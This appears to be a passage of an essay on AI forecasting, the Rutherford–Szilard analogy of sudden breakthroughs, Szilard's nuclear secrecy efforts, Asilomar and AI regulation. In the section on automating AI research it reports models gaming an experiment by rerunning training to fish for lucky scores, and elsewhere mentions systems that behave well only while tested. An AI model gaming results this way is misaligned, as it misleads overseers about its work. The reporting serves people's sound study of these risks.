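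AI's recent surprises therefore count against paradigm skeptics more than they illustrate Szilard's kind of surprise. Experts repeatedly said that a task needed something current methods lacked, and somebody then did it by extending those methods. This is a reason to raise P(C), the chance that current methods are enough, which also raises the total risk in most of the earlier examples. Success at Go and in mathematics weakens the case for treating each gap as proof of a missing idea, though it does not show that extending current methods will produce every remaining ability.

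### Todd's scoring

Mathematics was the most dramatic case in a broader pattern. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened since:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
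| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| First solution of a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

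Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, so a skeptic might have chosen forecasts that held up better. He reports that he and most other forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Some people also expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

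For the Rutherford–Szilard argument, the kind of mistake Todd made matters more than its size. He correctly predicted that four existing sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computation for each question, would keep working. His main mistake was expecting the rapid pace of 2024 to slow down again. A forecaster could have avoided most of his errors by extrapolating more boldly, without imagining any new idea.

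### Which canaries have fallen

AI has clearly passed the limited Turing test, one of Etzioni's four canaries. Ordinary chatbots have been able to hold a substantive conversation on almost any subject for several years, and they can solve Winograd schemas such as the one about the trophy that will not fit in the suitcase. Self-driving cars, another canary, have partly arrived. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its own studies report fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads, but its cars operate only in areas the company has prepared. AI doctors are harder to judge, because models have outperformed physicians on written cases, but Etzioni asked for a machine that could manage everything a doctor does.

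The remaining canary, or warning sign, is a program that formulates its own learning problems. In 2020 Etzioni wrote that such a program did not seem anywhere close. AI agents now propose training methods, design experiments to test them and interpret the results, so this warning sign has at least partly appeared.

As Yudkowsky predicted, these events did not act as a fire alarm. When machines learned to converse, some people took it as a sign that human-level AI was near, while others decided that conversation was easier than they had thought. But Yudkowsky also expected it to remain embarrassing to call human-level AI imminent until very near the end, and in some circles it is no longer embarrassing. In November 2026 Aaronson wrote that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to begin improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. Unless they are wrong, Yudkowsky's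 reasoning implies that very little is left of the ample time Etzioni predicted.

### Whether AI could find the missing idea

Paradigm skepticism would offer little comfort if models that could never become superhuman themselves were able to find the idea that current methods lack.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no Internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but only 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seemed to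 come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training still could not fully match it, so it was hard to carry out an idea as well as to have one.

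This evidence covers only one technique and a handful of models, but it is the most direct available, and it supports the skeptics. The human technique refined current methods, and an AI that cannot rediscover a refinement is unlikely to find what Russell or LeCun thinks is missing. Feedback probably explains part of the contrast with mathematics. A computer can check each step of a proof, but training experiments are slow, expensive and noisy, and a model can misinterpret the results or mislead its supervisors about them. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast and that models would have scored far worse a year earlier.

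OpenAI is more optimistic. Pachocki wrote in November that many fundamental advances in pretraining, in quick succession like those in mathematics, were conceivable as soon as 2027. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI measures it by log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

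Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

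Russell said in December 2025 that chatbots had more or less reached a plateau. For pretraining at OpenAI, the data up to then make this look reasonable. The acceleration began about two months later. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as a rare disclosure that contradicted talk of a plateau. But OpenAI published the data only on 22 November, some nine months after the change. Until then, the people best placed to notice the acceleration worked at OpenAI, as one would expect if Yudkowsky is right that outsiders see the leading edge late.

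AI did not necessarily cause the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. This explanation fits the timing, and anyone who credits AI with the whole acceleration needs to rule it out.

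METR found more direct evidence at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

Faster research does not necessarily produce new ideas faster, since AI may mostly be speeding up engineering. But suppose AI doubled the annual chance of a breakthrough. If that chance was originally 2 percent, the probability of a breakthrough within 25 years would rise from 40 percent to 64 percent. If it was only 0.1 percent, the probability would rise from 2.5 percent to about 5 percent. AI's help would therefore alarm people who already thought breakthroughs fairly likely, but those who thought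 them very rare would barely change their views unless that help became much greater.

### Is a proof of P ≠ NP near?

Two computer scientists are now having much the same dispute about P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. One example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because there are only 44,850 pairs to look at, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

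Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he explains that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. He sees no good approach, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A month earlier, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that in 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and had failed to imagine that it would soon find the proofs itself. He had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that this problem needed techniques AI would not come up with on its own.

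Aaronson has come to the opposite view. On 25 November, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that experts had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. OpenAI then proved that the work needed to multiply large matrices grows, at best, roughly as the size of the matrix raised to the power 9/4. Many experts had expected the power to be 2.

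A preliminary result can still be far from the main one. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with *n* = 1,000,000 rows, Anthropic's proof implies that, ignoring constants, it takes at least about *n*<sup>2.4</sup>. The best known method needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is vastly larger. Fortnow can reasonably reply that a weak result is not a sign that somebody will soon prove a much stronger one.

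A reader named Patrick raised a different objection under Fortnow's post. If AI can soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, then Fortnow's "not in my lifetime" implies that people would not solve P versus NP in centuries. As a rough estimate, the 117-year half-life given earlier for mathematical conjectures means that about 83 percent of open conjectures would be resolved in 300 years of ordinary research. That makes Fortnow's prediction look bold, even though P versus NP is surely harder than most conjectures and nobody knows whether AI's effort converts so directly into human years.

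Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson can describe a proof that P ≠ NP. Fortnow infers from the lack of an approach that a proof is far away, but this follows only if a good approach would normally be visible well before a proof. The matrix multiplication result is some evidence that this is no longer so. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and he learned during a meal that OpenAI had done it.

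## What acting early has achieved

If the missing idea may come with little warning, people have to start preparing before anyone has it. The Rutherford–Szilard argument assumes that preparing that early can do some good. Szilard's own efforts are an obvious test, because he began trying to control nuclear weapons in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew that a neutron could split uranium.

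### The secret patent

Szilard asked the British government to keep his chain-reaction patent secret. The War Office refused, but according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, with the support of Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Szilard had warned that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones and that foreign powers might use them.

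Szilard knew that a secret patent could not stop a German physicist from having the same idea. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard wanted the patent to interest British officials enough to pay for research, but they never did. In his view, the patent was mainly useful because it kept Szilard thinking about the problem, so that he was well prepared when the news of fission came.

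In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patents, and found scientific secrecy alien. They were right that the mechanisms he had in mind would not work, which made it easy to dismiss the warning too. Szilard had expected this reaction, and wrote to Lindemann that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

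The early action Szilard most wanted was a search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He failed to raise money for it, which may have been fortunate, because the search could have made the danger worse. If he had found a way to test uranium properly in 1935, Germany could have learned of fission four years before the war instead of nine months before it. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad the search had not got under way in Britain, since it might have led to a German bomb before a British or American one.

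### The telegram to Paris

The discovery of fission made the problem more urgent and ended Szilard's head start. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris about the possibility of a bomb. He suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and said he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

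Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. After German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to accept a majority decision and ask the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

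Their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March with a workable plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that it could succeed but went along, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

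Joliot refused. He first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported on neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that the report concerned delayed neutrons, which were harmless. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science.
- He expected a bomb to need tons of natural uranium and to be many years away, if anyone could build one at all.
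- If a rival published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
- He doubted that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came only from two refugees.

These reasons were mostly sensible given what Joliot knew, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have removed the last one. The French paper on the number of neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. It alerted physicists in Britain and Germany, who wrote to their governments, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. Weart judges that Szilard's effort failed disastrously after "coming within an inch of success". He may overstate what Szilard could have achieved, since a chain reaction was by then an obvious idea and other laboratories could have measured the neutrons.

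Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep the figure secret. This probably mattered, because the German physicists could have used the figure to correct their mistake about graphite. At Princeton, Louis Turner delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element suitable for fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

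Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step of the same process, apparently without seeing its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order. Physicists had rejected a similar scheme in 1935, when they did not yet know what they would be hiding and Europe was not at war.

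### The Einstein letter

Szilard is best known for persuading Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. The letter warned that Germany might build atomic bombs. Physics World repeats the usual account that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

Wellerstein thinks Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made almost no difference to when the United States built the bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to coordinate research. One of his advisers already knew about fission and the navy was looking into it, so Wellerstein thinks a similar committee would have appeared anyway. On his blog, Restricted Data, he asks what would have happened without Einstein to argue against histories that credit the bomb to a few great men.

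Later events support him. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and sent a report to Washington, where the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and Lawrence helped persuade the government to commit to building a bomb. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the three years before this commitment and $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, in the three years after it.

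### Grace's verdict on Szilard

Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers, examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. Szilard correctly predicted a chain reaction, a bomb and its importance in a conflict with Germany. His patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military. His other secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much, because that project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The Einstein letter alerted Roosevelt, but the committee formed in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work on the bomb.

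Szilard may also have hastened the bomb. He meant the letter to speed up American research, and if the usual account is right, it brought nuclear weapons forward. If Wellerstein is right, the letter did neither much good nor much harm. Szilard's technical work is stronger evidence that he hastened the bomb, because he helped Fermi design the first reactor, and the United States needed reactors to make plutonium. Wellerstein thinks even Szilard's calls for secrecy prompted other physicists to think seriously about weapons. Szilard did all this to keep Germany from being the only country with a bomb. That was a reasonable aim in 1939, but people who fear a technology in a rival's hands have a motive to build it themselves.

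Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it grew into the Manhattan Project's system of secrecy. Most of those who built that system expected it to end soon after the war, but it became permanent. Szilard, Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, also foresaw a nuclear arms race. Bush urged the government to accept international control of the bomb before any other country had one. The idea had wide support, even among military men, until relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and the three men's foresight changed very little. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases in which people had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful, he mentioned forecasts of nuclear-tipped rockets, but the main response to those had been to invest in the rockets.

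### Asilomar

Biologists did better in the 1970s, though they acted much later in their technology's development. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The laboratory planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli* next. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, warned that this could create bacteria that spread cancer, and Berg stopped. The following year, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms.

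In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. Donald Fredrickson, who soon afterwards became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls the meeting as "both exciting and confusing" in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The scientists ended the moratorium and agreed on guidelines that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and postponed the most dangerous ones. The NIH made compliance a condition of funding, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

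The Asilomar precautions came after the breakthrough in genetic engineering but before nearly all of its uses, such as bacteria that make human insulin. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the risks the conference addressed were "overwhelmingly immediate". David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Asilomar therefore resembles the secrecy of 1940 more than the patent of 1934, and it is weak support for working on a danger before anyone knows the method behind it.

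Berg's committee also had advantages that Szilard lacked. Its members were among the most eminent people in their field, while the scientists who contacted Joliot were two refugees. A single agency paid for much of the work and could enforce the rules. Leading AI companies have their own money, and each of them falls behind the others if it stops alone.

The danger that worried the biologists turned out to be almost nonexistent. Grace does not think this proves them wrong, because an unlikely catastrophe can still justify precautions, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She also asked how much the guidelines would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If it causes stomach aches, there will be half as many, but if a single escape would destroy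 civilization, the procedures delay that by only about a month. Russell's worry about superhuman AI is of the second kind, so making failures less frequent would help little unless people used the extra time to find a better solution.

### Mars and the asteroid

Asilomar's organizers could begin with risks that already existed. Some AI researchers think their own field should wait until it has such risks to address. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

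In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also called the comparison with Mars misleading, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while governments and companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

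Astronomers would know the asteroid's date and path, but nobody knows when or how superhuman AI will arrive. Suppose that preparation takes 20 years and that a new method has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year. If work starts today, the chance that the method arrives before the work is finished is 33 percent. If work starts in ten years, the chance is 45 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, the figures are about 2 and 3 percent. Following Ng's advice to wait therefore raises the chance of being unprepared by twelve percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

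Experts have misjudged before how soon a discovery would be put to use. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 mostly thought the uses of fission too distant to examine carefully. They assumed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation, but the first one was built six years later.

### Work that would survive a new method

Starting early helps only if there is something useful to do. Yann LeCun doubts that there is, because he thinks nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. In 2024 he compared the attempt to asking in 1925 how to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers could hardly have made jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the turbojet.

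The history above mostly supports him. Szilard achieved little while he did not know which reaction he was trying to control, and physicists could keep the right facts secret only after they knew which facts those were. The biologists wrote their guidelines for experiments they already knew how to do. Even then, their most specific measure, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, was hardier than they had believed. The general improvement in laboratory safety was more valuable, and Berg later counted it among Asilomar's most important results.

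LeCun's objection is strongest against techniques tied to one architecture, or way of building AI, such as reading the reasoning that a language model writes out or studying how it stores facts in its network. This work is valuable if current methods lead to superhuman AI, but much of it would be wasted if they do not.

Testing should hold up better if the methods of building AI change. Tests of whether a system will deceive its user, copy itself to another computer or help someone make a weapon measure what the system does, regardless of how it works inside. Evaluators would have to adapt the tests, and a more capable system might recognize a test and behave well only until it was over. But an organization with trained staff, access to developers and a habit of publishing unfavorable results would still be useful.

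Theory about objectives is the most general work, since Russell's argument about fixed objectives applies to any method. LeCun disputes its conclusion. Russell quotes him as saying that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, and replied that almost any objective would give a machine a reason to preserve itself. LeCun's claim is also about machines whose design nobody knows, so he evidently agrees that some things about them can be settled in advance. Such theory may be too general for an engineer to use in deciding what to build. In 2014 Russell wanted safety to be part of AI in the way that containment is part of fusion research. But a fusion reactor does not work without containment, so its designers cannot leave it out, whereas a dangerous AI system may work very well and make money.

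Laws and institutions can also stay useful after AI methods change, if people design them to. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This threshold suits current methods, but it could miss the machine that Steven Byrnes expects, which would need far less computing power. A rule based on what a system can do would be harder to enforce but less likely to go out of date.

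Early work may not be enough even if much of it remains useful. Suppose that 12 of the 20 years of preparation can happen before anyone has the missing idea, and that building the machine then takes four years, about as long as the first reactor took after the discovery of fission. Eight years of preparation would remain, with only four years to do it. Someone would have to delay the machine by four years, and only a government or an agreement among developers could do that. People can prepare such an agreement in advance without knowing anything about the method, whereas Szilard tried to arrange one by telegram after the race had begun.

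### How small a chance is enough

Whether preparing is worth the effort also depends on how likely the danger is. In 2014 Russell asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was "more-than-infinitesimal", and he mentioned gray goo and strangelets in the same passage. A critic can reply that this standard would justify alarm about almost anything, since few imaginable disasters have a probability of exactly zero.

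As a rule for deciding what to do, the standard is much too weak. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and a program of work would remove 1 percent of the risk. At $10 million per life, roughly what American agencies use to judge regulations, the program is worth at most:

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Value of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
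| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $800 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $8 trillion |

All of these probabilities are more than infinitesimal, but the first would not justify a week of one researcher's time, while the last would justify one of the largest projects in history. Strangelets belong near the top of the table. Physicists were right to spend a little on checking whether a collider might produce them, and they had no reason to do more once the corrected bound came out below one in a trillion. In a 2026 survey, the median expert put the risk from AI at 2 percent if progress is slow, which is far from the top of the table, although the survey also counted catastrophes that kill only a tenth of humanity. The risk from AI would therefore meet a higher standard than the one Russell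 set.

The calculation counts only people alive today, a weakness that favors the critic. If it also counted the trillions who might live later, even the first row could look urgent, and the results would no longer separate serious dangers from silly ones. The best protection against this is to ask for a plausible mechanism before assigning any probability, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg did with the dropped pencil.

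Whether acting now is justified depends as much on its cost as on the size of the risk. Spending a few hundred million dollars on theory and testing is easy to defend if the risk is one in a thousand. A worldwide halt to AI development could cost trillions, partly by delaying or preventing medical advances, so it is justified only if the risk is higher or the halt would remove much more of it. "Concern now" covers both policies, and accepting the argument for one doesn't commit a person to the other.

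Russell's answer to Ng adds a third test, which is whether anyone is trying hard to build the technology. AI differs greatly from gray goo on this test, since no company is spending billions on self-copying nanomachines. The test is sensible, because a large research effort is a good reason to worry, but it would have given the wrong answer about nuclear energy in 1933. Badash and colleagues write that scientists who studied radioactivity were trying to understand the atom, not to put its energy to practical use. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a weapon when they found fission. The lack of a large research effort is therefore only a modest reason not to worry.

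### From research goals to red lines

Russell's view of what concern about AI requires has changed a great deal. In 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he considered such regulation infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. He explained on a World Economic Forum podcast that the letter was meant to stop companies from developing and releasing more powerful models until regulation could catch up, and that some people had mistaken it for a ban on AI research. That September, according to Fortune (2023), he called for red lines, limits on AI behavior that would put a company's survival at risk if its systems crossed them. He said the world could not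 wait 30 or 40 years for regulation.

Fortune (2025) reports that the letter Russell signed in October 2025 called for a ban instead of a pause. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that the method of making AGI safe should have to convince scientists and win broad public acceptance before developers proceed. He wanted developers to prove that their systems are both safe and beneficial to people. Requiring such proof is in effect a licensing system, like the ones for new medicines and nuclear power stations.

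Russell also thinks many AI company leaders want governments to intervene. *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, in Noema, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would like to stop if everyone else did. No company can stop alone, because its investors would replace the chief executive. Russell reads such statements as a signal to governments. One chief executive told him that governments would not act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best case. Russell had argued in 2019 that it would be bad for the industry too. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl.

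Most of this case does not depend on an unforeseen breakthrough. Companies are racing, some of their leaders say they cannot stop alone, and their systems already behave in ways the companies did not intend. These are reasons for rules whether or not current methods ever produce superhuman AI. The possibility of a breakthrough bears on how long the rules should last. If AI reached a plateau, companies would ask governments to drop rules that seemed unnecessary, and Russell could answer that a new method might arrive after the rules were gone.

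Russell's rules would also be least able to control a breakthrough. No licensing authority could have stopped Szilard from having his idea on a walk, and one that tried to stop his successors would have to regulate basic research, which Russell called infeasible in 2014. It could act only when somebody tried to build the machine. Building the atomic bomb took factories, hundreds of tons of uranium and, at its peak, about one in every thousand Americans, so a government with access to the sites could hardly have missed it. If the next AI method also needs giant data centers, regulators will be able to inspect them, but they may not know where to look if it runs on the modest hardware that Byrnes expects.
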